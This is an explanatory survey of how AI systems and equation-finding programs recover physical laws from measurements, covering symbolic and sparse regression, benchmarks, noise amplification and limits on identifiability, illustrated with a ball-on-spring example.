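# Discovery of physical laws from noisy data by AI systems: what has been shown and where it falls short

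## What recovering a physical law from measurements involves

Automated discovery of physical laws is a field of artificial intelligence research in which a program searches measurements of a physical system for the equations that govern it. One of the first such programs, BACON, appeared in 1978 and looked for constant ratios, products and differences in tables of numbers. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, sees today's equation-finding methods as a continuation of that work. The field now also includes neural networks that learn to predict motion, and agents, which are language models that run code, choose experiments and act over many steps. Much of the testing uses classical mechanics, because its laws have been known for centuries and the answers are easy to check.

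A physical law is a relation between measurable quantities that holds across many situations, not only the one recorded. The data are usually a trajectory, which is a record of positions, and sometimes velocities, at successive times. A program may look for an equation of motion, which gives an object's acceleration in terms of positions, velocities and fixed properties such as mass. It may instead look for a conserved quantity, such as energy, which is a combination of measured quantities whose value stays constant as the system moves. Real recordings contain observation noise, the random error in each measurement, which researchers often state as a fraction of the signal.

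### One ball on one spring

Suppose a ball attached to a wall by a spring slides without friction on a table, and an instrument records its position without noise. Let x be the ball's displacement in metres from its resting position and t the time in seconds, and suppose the recording is x = 0.1 cos 2t. The ball starts 10 centimetres from its resting position, passes through it to the other side, and returns to its starting point after π (about 3.1) seconds.

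The velocity v is the rate at which x changes, and calculus gives v = −0.2 sin 2t. The acceleration a is the rate at which v changes, so a = −0.4 cos 2t. That is −4 times the position at every moment:

a = −4x

This is the equation of motion. Time no longer appears in it, so anyone who knows where the ball is and how fast it is moving can calculate the rest of the motion.

The conserved quantity takes one more step. The squared velocity is 0.04 sin² 2t, four times the squared position is 0.04 cos² 2t, and the squares of the sine and cosine of one angle always add up to 1. So

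v² + 4x² = 0.04

throughout, as a few moments from the recording confirm:

| t (s) | x (m) | v (m/s) | a (m/s²) | v² + 4x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 | −0.400 | 0.04 |
| π/6 | 0.050 | −0.173 | −0.200 | 0.04 |
| π/4 | 0 | −0.200 | 0 | 0.04 |
| π/2 | −0.100 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.04 |

Given only columns of numbers, a symbolic regression program searches for a simple formula that fits them, varying both the formula's form and its constants. *Call for Action* (2025), a paper on how to compare such programs, contrasts this with traditional fitting, which starts from a fixed form, say a = cx, and looks only for the number c. Sparse regression lies between the two. The designer fixes a list of candidate terms, perhaps x, v, x², xv and x³, and the program keeps the few it needs. If the measured positions are noisy, even the first step, calculating velocity and acceleration, is difficult because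 differentiation magnifies the errors.

### What that recording leaves open

Textbook mechanics describes the same ball with two more quantities, its mass m and the stiffness k of the spring. The spring pulls with a force −kx, and by Newton's second law force equals mass times acceleration, so ma = −kx. The University of Texas at Austin's *Mass on Spring* solves this equation and shows that the ball oscillates as a cosine with angular frequency √(k/m). In the example that frequency is 2, so k/m is 4, and the recording determines only this ratio. For instance, a 1-kilogram ball on a spring with a stiffness of 4 newtons per metre moves exactly like a 100-gram ball on a spring with a stiffness of 0.4 newtons per metre.

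Energy has the same gap. The textbook energy is ½mv² + ½kx², which here equals ½m(v² + 4x²), or 0.02 joules for each kilogram of ball. A program that reports v² + 4x² has found the energy only up to an unknown factor, ½m. Using a more complex mechanical system does not always help. *Trajectory Synthesis for Fisher Information Maximization* (2017), a robotics paper on choosing informative motions, describes a cart carrying a two-link pendulum with undamped joints. No trajectory allows separate estimates of the two link masses, since scaling both together leaves the fit unchanged.

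The recording alone does not determine even the equation of motion. The formula a = −100x(v² + 4x²) fits it as perfectly as a = −4x does, because the bracket equals 0.04 throughout. If the ball were released from 20 centimetres instead of 10, a = −4x would predict an initial acceleration of 0.8 m/s² towards the middle, while the longer formula would predict 3.2 m/s². A program that prefers short formulas will correctly pick a = −4x, but only because of that preference.

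### From one spring to Newton's second law

Separating mass from force requires more balls and more springs. Suppose ball A on the first spring gives a ratio k/m of 4, and ball B on the same spring gives 2. If the spring pulls equally hard on both at the same stretch, B has twice the mass of A. Now attach each ball to a stiffer spring. If A gives 12 and B gives 6, the ratios still differ by a factor of two, although that factor could have changed with the spring. This agreement justifies treating mass as a property of the ball. Ten balls and ten springs give a hundred such ratios, which can all be calculated from nineteen numbers. There is one number for each ball and each spring, minus one because the unit of mass is arbitrary.

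Physicists worked out this logic long before computers. In 1867 Ernst Mach defined mass solely through the accelerations that bodies produce in one another, as Physics Today's *Ernst Mach on bodies and buckets* recounts. In *An improvement of Mach's definition of mass*, Zanchini and Barletta (2006) completed the definition by proving that the ratio of two masses does not depend on which third body serves as the reference, and they introduced force only after defining mass.

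If force just means mass times acceleration, Newton's second law is true by definition and no experiment could contradict it. In *On the definition of force*, a physics-teaching note from ComPADRE, Joe Redish argues that the law still has content because the same few rules, which give force in terms of position, stretch, charge or velocity, apply in many situations. Redish counts eight kinds of force that describe almost everything from molecules to galaxies. If every new situation needed its own force, Redish argues, the law would be useless. That the same rules apply across situations cannot be established from a single recording, however clean, so a system that claims to have found the second law must have compared many experiments.

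The relation a = −4x describes one ball on one spring. *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025), which presents a program that rediscovers mechanics from simulated experiments, calls such a relation a specific law and calls one that holds across diverse experiments a general law. The difference is a matter of degree, since even the rule that a spring's pull is proportional to its stretch fails when the stretch is large. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) also treats being a law as a matter of degree. It takes the basic unit of explanation to be the mechanism, meaning the parts and interactions that produce an observed regularity, and regards a law as a mechanism of exceptionally broad scope.

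### What designers supply in advance

Kepler's third law says that the cube of a planet's distance from the Sun is proportional to the square of its orbital period. The program BACON found this relation too. *Prediction and Inference* (2024) points out that BACON started from a list of distances and periods, whereas Kepler had only the positions of planets as seen from Earth at different times and had to guess that distance and period were the quantities to relate. BACON's developers had also left out all irrelevant variables and measurement noise, according to *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (2020).

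What designers provide before the search starts are its built-in assumptions. For the spring they might be these:

| Assumption | Example with balls and springs |
|---|---|
| Variables | Columns for position and velocity, in place of raw video |
| Object types | Labels that mark one thing as a ball and another as a spring |
| Operations | Addition, multiplication and differentiation, or a fixed list of candidate terms |
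| Symmetries | A rule that the law is the same today as tomorrow |
| Experiments | The choice of which ball goes on which spring, and where it starts |

The variables are perhaps the most important thing people supply to a discovery system. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, note that each frame of a small colour video of a swinging pendulum has 49,152 numbers, while two numbers, the angle and its rate of change, describe the pendulum's state completely. A single frame cannot supply both, because it contains no motion. Well-known equation finders were given such variables from the start, including an earlier one from the same laboratory that took in angles and angular velocities. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), a review of the field, reports that almost all methods take the variables as given. A designer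 who chooses the variables can also leave one out by mistake. It then becomes a hidden variable, a quantity or object that affects the data but is not among the measurements, such as an unnoticed magnet under the table.

A search can find only laws that its permitted operations can express. In King's words, "A scientist can discover only what its language enables it to represent." Sparse regression, for example, cannot return a law that contains a sine if its list of candidate terms has none. A built-in symmetry can instead fix part of the answer in advance. Some neural networks have a structure that guarantees energy conservation, so it would be odd to credit them with discovering that energy is conserved.

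A system may receive a finished dataset, pick experiments from a menu or design its own. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent's choice of experiments affects its score. In the paper's simulated worlds, the agent normally decides where to place test particles and how fast to launch them. An alternative mode draws those starting conditions at random, so any difference in score between the two modes reflects the agent's choices.

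Words like "autonomous" and "unsupervised" mean little unless the reader knows what a system's designers supplied. Fang and colleagues describe AI-Newton as working without supervision or prior physical knowledge. That is fair in that nobody gave it the concepts of mass or energy, but its designers did supply 46 predefined experiments, the object types, the coordinates and the allowed operations. Chen and colleagues also claim to use no prior knowledge of the physics, and their method starts at a much earlier stage, with video. It also stops earlier. It estimates how many variables a system has and proposes candidates for them, but it doesn't produce a formula relating them. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II* (2020) says that researchers often gloss over the "substantial" manual work of setting the goal and narrowing the search.

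King proposes a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. A program that fits a formula to a supplied table would be at level 1, where people define the task and interpret the result. At level 3, a system selects and runs its own experiments, but people set the question and the range of experiments it can choose from. Level 5 includes identifying the important problems and inventing new concepts. King wants autonomy reported separately from capability, since a level 3 system may make an important discovery and a level 5 system may produce trivial or incorrect work.

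### How researchers judge an answer

The most common test is prediction on held-out data, which the researchers keep back from the system and use only to check its answer. How much this test reveals depends on where those data come from. Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026), in *ERBench*, a benchmark for equation-finding programs, give the example of an object that cools more and more slowly as it approaches room temperature. They fitted a polynomial, a sum of powers of time, to the first 35 minutes. It matched that period closely but predicted that the object would later become colder than its surroundings. Held-out points from within the 35 minutes would not have revealed this error.

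Symbolic recovery is stricter because the program must find a formula mathematically equivalent to the true one. The two tests can rank programs differently. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) reports that its symbolic regression program, which is guided by a neural network, had the highest recovery rate on every dataset tried but was only among the top two for predictive accuracy. Papers also use different rules for what counts as equivalent, which makes their recovery rates hard to compare. Kahlmeyer and colleagues accept a formula if it differs from the true one only by a constant offset or a constant factor. Under that rule, −5x would count as a recovery of −4x, though a prediction test would catch the wrong coefficient. In *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking*, Martinek (2025) replaced the single target formula with a list of acceptable forms and stopped each search as soon as it found one of them.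 One existing program then had a recovery rate of 44.7%, compared with 26.7% in an earlier study of the same problems.

The remaining way to judge an answer is by how well it explains the phenomenon. A correct formula may not be enough, as an old example from philosophy, repeated by Posner and colleagues, illustrates. Given the angle of the sun, one can use the same equation to calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height or the height from the shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height.

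Graders usually compare a written explanation with a description of the true mechanism. Wiemann and colleagues do this with a second language model and a human-written rubric, and they found that the model with the lowest prediction error did not give the best explanations. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) also checks whether the agent's own experiments support its explanation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law in 16.7% of cases but had adequate evidence in none, so its discovery score was zero. *EurekaBench* (2026), which covers several sciences, reports that agents beat human scientists on predictive accuracy but fall well short of them on scientific insight. These grades depend on a judge's reading of prose, so they are weaker evidence than a measured prediction error, but a low prediction error cannot replace them.

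### Why researchers test on laws already known

Most of these tests ask for a law that people found long ago, because the answer is then straightforward to grade. If the law were unknown, nobody could say whether the program got it right. Kahlmeyer and colleagues argue that the method that most reliably recovers known equations is also the most credible for finding new ones.

That argument assumes the program worked from the data, but a language model has also been trained on textbooks that contain the known laws. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found that such models reproduce known laws from memory but struggle to find new structure. One remedy is to keep the test formulas secret, as Kahlmeyer and colleagues do. Another is to use an altered law, which is a known law changed so that the remembered answer is wrong. For example, gravity might weaken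 with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2.

The argument also assumes that undiscovered laws resemble known ones, which Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) doubt in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* A test built around a known law supplies the question and often the right variables. Einstein developed general relativity from abstract principles and compared it with observation later, rather than fitting data on Mercury's orbit. They suggest a harder test of rediscovery, in which a system trained without general relativity receives only observations that predate the theory and some consistency requirements, and must invent comparable principles. They also warn that parts of chemistry, biology and materials physics may have no compact law to find, so even a system that passed this test or recovered every textbook formula could find nothing there.

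## How much noisy measurements can determine

Even where a compact law exists, the measurements may not contain enough information to find it. The spring recording in the previous section had no noise. A real instrument might add a random error of about 1 millimetre to each position. That is only 1% of the ball's largest displacement, but it can be far too much for a program that needs accelerations.

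### How differentiation amplifies noise

If the instrument records a position every h seconds, the program has to calculate the acceleration. The standard formula, the central second difference, combines three neighbouring positions:

a(t) ≈ [x(t + h) − 2x(t) + x(t − h)] / h²

Suppose the errors in the positions are independent and each has standard deviation s. Their contributions to the variance (the square of the standard deviation) then add. The two outer positions contribute s² each, and the middle one contributes 4s² because the formula doubles it. The bracket therefore has a variance of 6s², and the random error in the acceleration has a standard deviation of √6·s/h².

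Perfect positions would still leave an error. Expanding x(t + h) and x(t − h) in powers of h shows that the formula gives the true acceleration plus about h²/12 times the fourth derivative of position. This second error is a bias, meaning that it is the same every time. For x = 0.1 cos 2t the fourth derivative is 1.6 cos 2t, so the bias reaches about 0.13h². With s = 1 mm, and a largest true acceleration of 0.4 m/s², the errors are:

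| Time step h (s) | Random error (m/s²) | Largest bias (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24.5 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 0.245 | 0.001 |
| 0.37 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

At 100 readings per second, the noise in the estimated acceleration is 61 times the largest true acceleration. Longer steps reduce the noise but increase the bias, so they help only up to a point. Velocity estimates are less noisy because they need only one differentiation. Their random error at a step of h = 0.01 s is 0.07 m/s, about a third of the ball's top speed. In *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations*, Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok (2024) derive the same trade-off for difference formulas in general. As the step shrinks, the noise in a first derivative grows as 1/h, in a second derivative as 1/h², and so on.

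These errors can produce a simple formula with the wrong constant. At h = 0.5 s and without noise, the calculated accelerations lie exactly on the line a = −3.68x. At h = 0.01 s, an ordinary least-squares fit of calculated acceleration to measured position gives roughly a = −8x, twice the correct value, and a longer recording does not help. The fit is wrong because each position error affects both the measured position and the calculated acceleration. When a reading is too far to the right, the calculated acceleration is too strong to the left, as it would be with a stiffer spring.

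### What the remedies cost

Komarov, van Breugel and Kutz (2025) write in *A Taxonomy of Numerical Differentiation Methods* that beginners often default to difference formulas, although these are among the worst choices for real data. The usual alternative is to smooth the positions first. Komarov and colleagues explain that all noise reduction is essentially low-pass filtering, which keeps slow variations and removes fast ones. It works for the spring because the ball moves slowly while the errors jump from one reading to the next. If the ball hit something, the filter would also blur the collision. Some noise varies slowly too, and no filter can separate it from the motion.

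*Discovery of Physics from Data* (2019) compares smoothed and unsmoothed difference formulas on a simulated trajectory. Smoothing over 35 readings helped greatly as the noise increased, but the unsmoothed central formula estimated velocity more accurately when the data were relatively clean.

Repeating the experiment avoids blurring, but it takes many recordings. Averaging n identical releases divides the random error by √n and leaves the bias unchanged. Reducing the random error to 0.04 m/s², a tenth of the largest acceleration, takes 38 recordings at h = 0.1 s and 375,000 at h = 0.01 s.

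Another approach is to avoid differentiating the data at all. Take the candidate law a = cx, where c is unknown, multiply both sides by a smooth function φ(t), and integrate over a window of time. If φ and its rate of change are zero at both ends of the window, integrating by parts twice moves the two derivatives from x to φ:

∫ φ″x dt = c ∫ φx dt

This is the weak form of the equation. The analyst chooses φ, so its second derivative φ″ has no noise. For the spring, φ = sin² t works over one full oscillation, from t = 0 to t = π. The left integral is then 0.314 and the right one is −0.0785, so c = −4. Readings every 0.01 s with 1 mm of noise gave useless accelerations point by point. Here the same readings give c with a random error of only about 0.1%, because errors of opposite sign largely cancel in the integrals.

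*Weak SINDy* (Messenger and Bortz, 2020) added the weak form to SINDy, a widely used sparse regression program. *Benchmarking sparse system identification with low-dimensional chaos* (2023) found that the weak form generally gave the smallest errors and recommends using it whenever possible. The analyst still has to choose the window. *Robust Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics via Least Trimmed Squares* (2026) notes that wider windows suppress more noise but may smooth out fast dynamics.

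The weak form can also give biased results when the law is nonlinear. If a measured position is x plus a random error with standard deviation s, the average of its cube is x³ + 3s²x. A program fitting a law with an x³ term will therefore tend to add a false term in x, which more data will not remove. In *Asymptotic consistency of the WSINDy algorithm in the limit of continuum data*, Messenger and Bortz (2022) proved that below a critical noise level the false terms are small enough for sparse regression to discard. Above that level, if the terms grow fast enough, the program is certain to report false ones as the readings become denser. Noise only rescales sine terms, and an error of 0.14 radians (8 degrees) in the angle changes the coefficient by about 1%. Messenger and Bortz also proved that applying a simple moving average to the data first removes the critical level for a broad class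 of equations, provided the candidate terms include the true ones.

### When noise hides the formula from every method

Enough noise can make a formula impossible to identify, however well the data are processed. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023) investigated how much noise this takes. They calculated the outputs of known two-variable formulas at 25 to 400 random points and added Gaussian noise, whose errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. They made 40 datasets at each noise level and used a search program to generate rival formulas for each dataset.

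The researchers compared formulas by description length, the amount of information needed to write down both the formula and the errors it leaves in the data. A longer formula takes more information to write down, but it may leave smaller errors. The amount needed for the formula itself depends on how plausible it was beforehand, which the researchers based on how often each operation occurs in a collection of real equations. The true formula is learnable from a dataset if no other formula has a shorter description. If formulas occur with the assumed frequencies, picking the shortest description is the best possible strategy, so when another formula has a shorter description than the true one, no other method can reliably identify the true formula from the data alone.

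The change from learnable to unlearnable was abrupt. For one formula with 100 points, the true version always won at low noise. It began to lose on some datasets when the noise reached about 0.6, and above 2 it lost on virtually all of them. The team derived an approximate threshold by comparing the true formula with a bare constant:

threshold noise ≈ √[ N⟨δ²⟩ / (2Δ + (k − 1) ln N) ]

Here N is the number of points, ⟨δ²⟩ is the variance of the true formula's output, and k is the number of adjustable constants in the formula. Δ is the extra description length of the formula compared with a bare constant. It equals the natural logarithm of how many times less plausible the formula was than the constant before seeing the data.

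With 100 direct readings of the spring's acceleration at exactly known positions spread over the oscillation, the threshold is about 0.76 m/s² if a = −4x was a thousand times less plausible beforehand than a constant acceleration. With 400 readings it doubles to 1.52 m/s². The calculation doesn't carry over directly to accelerations computed from noisy positions, because then both the positions and the accelerations contain errors, and neighbouring errors are related.

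The threshold is an upper bound, since some other rival may beat the true formula before the constant does. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) notes that near the transition, quite different formulas can describe the same data about equally well. The threshold also depends on prior expectations, so better prior knowledge would move it even if the instrument stayed the same.

Above the threshold, predictions were still as accurate as the noise allowed, even though the program had found the wrong formula. Good predictions of very noisy held-out data are therefore weak evidence that a program has found the law. For this problem, the formula for the threshold implies that enough points can overcome any finite amount of Gaussian noise. But *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* shows that for some problems about systems that change over time,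 no algorithm can succeed just by receiving more data.

### When two equations fit perfectly

Even noiseless data can fit more than one equation. The previous section's noiseless recording fits a = −100x(v² + 4x²) as well as a = −4x. Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022) showed in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* that an equation is unique within a class of formulas, such as all polynomials, exactly when the only formula in that class that equals zero on all the data is zero everywhere. For the spring, v² + 4x² − 0.04 is zero throughout the recording. Adding any multiple of it to −4x therefore gives another equation that fits, and the multiple −100x gives the longer equation above.

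The answer depends on which formulas the designer allows. The only linear formula in x and v that fits is a = −4x, but infinitely many polynomials also fit. If any smooth function is allowed, Scholl and colleagues prove that the data can determine a unique formula only if they come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of position and velocity, which data from one oscillation cannot do.

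A preference for short formulas gives the right answer for the spring, but it can also give the wrong one. Scholl and colleagues use the example of a solitary wave, a single hump that travels at a constant speed c without changing shape. It satisfies the Korteweg–De Vries equation, a standard model of shallow-water waves. It also satisfies the much shorter equation

∂u/∂t = −c · ∂u/∂x

where u is the height of the wave. This only says that the shape moves at speed c. The two equations disagree about a second wave twice as tall. In the Korteweg–De Vries equation the taller wave moves twice as fast, while in the short one every wave has the same speed. No analysis of the first wave alone, however precise, can settle the matter. According to Scholl and colleagues, the researchers who first reported this ambiguity could resolve it only because they already knew which equation they wanted.

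In *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) proved that this problem arises in every system with a conserved quantity. No finite number of trajectories determines such a system's equation of motion among all analytic functions, a class that includes polynomials, sines and exponentials. For the spring, a second release from 20 centimetres gives v² + 4x² = 0.16 instead of 0.04. The product (v² + 4x² − 0.04)(v² + 4x² − 0.16) is zero on both recordings, so adding it to −4x again gives a perfect fit. Each new release rules out some wrong equations, but longer ones still fit.

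Chaotic systems can avoid this problem because they keep visiting new states. Shumaylov and colleagues proved that a single trajectory is enough to determine the equations of the Lorenz system, a famous chaotic model. They suggest that benchmarks have hidden the difficulty by including many chaotic systems. In practice, a program can still find the spring's law by searching a restricted set of formulas or by using a known conservation law, but then the designer has supplied part of the answer.

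Ideally, a program would warn its user when several equations fit the data. Scholl and colleagues designed numerical tests for this, and Hauger and colleagues adapted them to noise. On their simulated examples with linear equations, the tests could confirm that an equation was unique at noise levels approaching 10⁻¹. With suitable difference formulas, they could detect a non-unique equation only at noise levels up to about 10⁻⁵. For more general equations, the limit for detecting non-uniqueness fell to 10⁻⁹. Hauger and colleagues point out that with too much noise, whether an equation is unique sometimes has no mathematical answer. At ordinary noise levels, a program may therefore be unable to tell whether its equation is the only candidate.

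In *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026) prove that one method finds the unique true law as the measurements approach being complete and noise-free, provided that the method can express the law and the data identify it.

### Why real instrument errors are harder

Gaussian noise of known size is about the easiest error to handle. The errors are independent and average to zero, so more readings reduce their effect at a predictable rate. An analyst who knows their size also knows how closely a correct formula should fit. A larger misfit than expected suggests a missing term, and a smaller one suggests that the formula is fitting noise.

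Many methods rely on the noise having certain properties. The proof by Messenger and Bortz assumes that errors are symmetric and unrelated from one reading to the next. The standard Kalman filter combines noisy readings with predictions from a model of the motion. Komarov and colleagues note that it gives the most probable estimate only if the noise is Gaussian, has zero mean and is uncorrelated over time.

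Real instruments also make systematic errors, which persist from one reading to the next and survive averaging. Small faults in the spring experiment would change the equation that fits best, even with no random noise at all:

| Fault | Equation that fits the readings |
|---|---|
| The zero point is off by 5 mm | a = −4x + 0.02 |
| The position reading drifts by 1 mm per second | a = −4x + 0.004t |
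| The clock runs 1% fast | a = −3.92x |
| An unnoticed magnet adds a tenth to the spring's pull | a = −4.4x |

The first fault looks like a constant force and the second like a law that changes with time. The last two are harder to notice because the equation keeps its correct form. With the magnet, the readings are accurate, but the program attributes the whole pull to the spring. If an error in the length scale makes every length read 2% too long, the equation is still a = −4x, but v² + 4x² comes out 4% too large.

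More data can even strengthen the case for a false term. Under the description-length criterion, an extra constant adds about ½ ln N to the description length, where N is the number of readings, while the better fit shortens it by an amount proportional to N. Suppose the acceleration readings have independent random errors of 0.245 m/s² and the zero-point fault adds 0.02 m/s² to each. Ignoring any penalty for the extra operation, the formula with the false constant has the shorter description after somewhat more than 1,000 readings, although the constant comes from the fault and not the spring.

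Exposing such faults usually requires changing the experiment rather than running it longer. If the position sensor were turned around, a real constant force would change sign in the readings, but a zero-point error would not. A second clock would reveal the timing fault, and moving the apparatus to another table would remove the magnet's pull. A simulation that only adds Gaussian noise to perfect trajectories contains none of these faults, so success there is weak evidence that a program could cope with them.

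## Finding equations of motion in simulated data from one system

Researchers develop most equation-finding programs on simulated data because they can generate as much of it as they want. The two main methods are evolutionary symbolic regression, which repeatedly combines and alters formulas and keeps those that fit best, and sparse regression, which starts with a list of possible terms and discards those that contribute little.

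### Breeding formulas

An evolutionary program stores each formula as a tree. In the tree for −4x, a multiplication sign sits at the top with the number −4 and the variable x below it, which makes three nodes. The longer formula that also fitted the spring recording, −100x(v² + 4x²), takes 13 nodes if each square counts as a multiplication. The program begins with small random trees and changes them by mutation and crossover. A mutation alters a single tree, for instance by turning x + v into x·v or by replacing v with a number. A crossover swaps branches between two trees.

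*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, an open-source program of this kind that researchers still build on. In *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for example, language-model agents steer it. By default, PySR runs 40 populations of 1,000 formulas, which evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. At each step it draws a small group of formulas at random, usually picks the one that fits best, and replaces the oldest formula with a mutated copy of it. Removing the oldest formula rather than the worst keeps a formula that fits well early on from taking over the population.

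After many such steps, PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically and adjusts their constants by numerical optimization. For the spring, evolution therefore only has to find a constant times x, such as 1.7x, and the optimizer changes 1.7 to −4. PySR simplifies only occasionally because a useless formula can mutate into a useful one. Cranmer gives the example of x·x − x·x, which equals zero but is one mutation away from x·x − x·y.

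A longer formula can almost always fit noisy data a little better, so the program has to balance error against complexity, which PySR measures by default as the number of nodes. It keeps the most accurate formula of each size. For the spring, the best formula with one node is a = 0, with a typical error of 0.28 m/s². With three nodes, the best is a = −4x, whose only remaining error is noise, and adding more nodes reduces the error very little. A sharp drop in error followed by a flat stretch suggests that the formula at the end of the drop is the right one, but doesn't prove it. PySR can also smooth noisy data first, or give less weight to readings with larger known errors.

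### Discarding terms from a list

In *Discovering governing equations from data*, Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) object that evolutionary search takes a lot of computation, copes badly with large systems and can overfit. Their alternative, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), relies on the observation that most equations of motion have only a few terms. The user builds a table with one row for each moment and one column for each candidate term. The central loop, about ten lines of code, uses least squares to fit the measured rate of change with all the columns at once, sets every coefficient below a cutoff to zero, refits the remaining terms, and repeats.

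The spring is small enough to do by hand. Let the unit of length be 10 centimetres, so that x runs from −1 to 1, and let the candidate terms be x, v, x² and x³. Suppose that eight readings over one oscillation give exact positions and velocities, but accelerations with errors of about 0.1:

| t (s) | x | v | x² | x³ | Measured a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −4.1 |
| π/8 | 0.71 | −1.41 | 0.5 | 0.35 | −2.7 |
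| π/4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3π/8 | −0.71 | −1.41 | 0.5 | −0.35 | 2.7 |
| π/2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 4.1 |
| 5π/8 | −0.71 | 1.41 | 0.5 | −0.35 | 2.9 |
| 3π/4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 7π/8 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.35 | −2.8 |

The first least-squares fit uses all four terms:

a = −3.75x − 0.02v + 0.02x² − 0.35x³

With a cutoff of 0.5, SINDy drops every term except x. Fitting x alone gives a = −4.01x. No coefficient is now below the cutoff in magnitude, so the procedure stops.

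The result depends heavily on the cutoff, and at 0.1 the false cubic term would have survived. Brunton and colleagues recommend testing the equations produced by different cutoffs on held-out data and choosing the cutoff at which extra terms stop helping. The units matter too. In metres, the first fit's coefficient on x is still −3.75, but its coefficient on x³ is about −35, so any cutoff high enough to remove the false term would also remove the true one. Users therefore have to put the columns on comparable scales first.

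When the data contain only positions, SINDy needs estimates of the derivatives, and differentiation adds noise. Brunton and colleagues smoothed the derivatives and tested the method on simple oscillators, the Lorenz system and a simulated fluid flowing past an obstacle. They note that experts took nearly 30 years to work out the dynamics of that flow. The example is impressive, but the researchers had first reduced the flow to the strengths of three patterns, so SINDy only had to relate those three numbers.

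### Splitting a formula into smaller ones

Long formulas are hard for an evolutionary search because it has to get all the parts right together. *AI Feynman* (2019) presents a program that looks for ways to break the problem into parts. In one example, a table lists the gravitational force between two bodies along with nine inputs: the gravitational constant G, two masses and six coordinates. The program also receives the units of every column. Both sides of a physical equation must have the same units, so the program can replace the nine inputs with six ratios that have no units, such as one mass divided by the other.

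It then trains a neural network to reproduce the table. The network can estimate the force at positions not in the table, so the program can test for symmetries. If shifting both bodies by the same amount along one axis leaves the force unchanged, the program replaces their two coordinates on that axis with the difference between them. This works for two axes and leaves four inputs. The program also uses the network to find that the force is separable, meaning it equals a function of the mass ratio multiplied by a function of the other three inputs. It solves for the two functions separately, fitting one polynomial to the first and another to the reciprocal of the second. When no such shortcut works, the program tries every formula, from shortest to longest.

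AI Feynman recovered all 100 equations in a test set drawn from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, a set of undergraduate textbooks. Eureqa, a commercial evolutionary program that grew out of work by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson, recovered 71. AI Feynman's developers had used those 100 equations to tune it, so 20 harder equations from more advanced textbooks are a better test. AI Feynman recovered 90% of these, while Eureqa recovered 15%. With Gaussian noise added to the output values, AI Feynman still recovered most of the original 100 equations at a noise level of 0.0001 times the output's typical size, and almost half at 0.01 times.

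The two failures on the harder set show how long a search can take when a formula is not split into simpler parts. One was the formula for the power that orbiting bodies radiate as gravitational waves. The neural network missed a separation, and trying formulas in order of length would then have taken about two years. For the other formula, from electrostatics, the same search would have taken about 100 times the age of the universe.

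People had chosen the variables for all of these problems. The gravitation table has columns for mass and force, which a program working from trajectories would have to infer by comparing many experiments. It also has a column for G. As *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (2023) points out, the problems treat constants of nature as inputs that vary freely, which no laboratory can arrange. Most of the equations do not describe motion at all. The scores are good evidence that AI Feynman can recover a formula from a table of the right variables, but little evidence of whether it can find a law in a recording.

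### How recovery falls with noise

Developers tend to test their own programs under their own conditions. *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021) introduced a shared benchmark, SRBench, and ran 14 symbolic regression methods on 252 datasets. For the 130 datasets with a known equation, the researchers added noise to the output at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 of the output's typical size. Without noise, AI Feynman recovered 53% of the known equations and the next best method recovered 27%. Other methods overtook it at higher noise. *Vitrify Exact Learning* (Irwin, Mathiasen and Etminan, 2026) lists AI Feynman's recovery rates on the textbook problems alone as 55.8% without noise, then 33.1%, 13.0% and 0.7% as the noise increases.

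This collapse probably comes from AI Feynman's method rather than from missing information in the data. For 100 direct readings of the spring's acceleration, the threshold formula from the previous section allows noise up to 2.7 times the typical size of the signal. That limit is lower for longer formulas, but noise of 0.001 is more than two thousand times smaller than 2.7. AI Feynman's tests for symmetry and separability need a very accurate copy of the function, and it takes far less noise to make the copy too inaccurate than to make the formula impossible to identify. Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, added a trade-off between accuracy and complexity and reported that the new version typically tolerated noise orders of magnitude larger than the original did.

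Only 14 of SRBench's known equations are equations of motion. *SysBio-SR* (2026), a newer benchmark built on systems biology, notes that they come from seven two-variable systems and that SRBench treats each system's two equations as separate problems. SRBench also supplies the rate of change as the output column, so the program never has to differentiate. At SRBench's heaviest setting, the noise in that column is a tenth of the signal. Accelerations calculated from noisy positions can be far noisier.

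### Where scores stand now

*Call for Action* reports the 2025 edition of *SRBench*, which Cava Lab's page lists as the current one. It compares 25 methods on 24 datasets, with 30 runs of each method on each dataset. No method came out ahead everywhere. Half the datasets come from science and are small and mostly noisy. On these, only one method recovered a first-principles equation, Leavitt's relation between the period of a pulsating star and its brightness. The recovered formula has three nodes (a number, a multiplication and the logarithm of the period), so the logarithm was apparently already a column in the data and the method only had to find a straight line.

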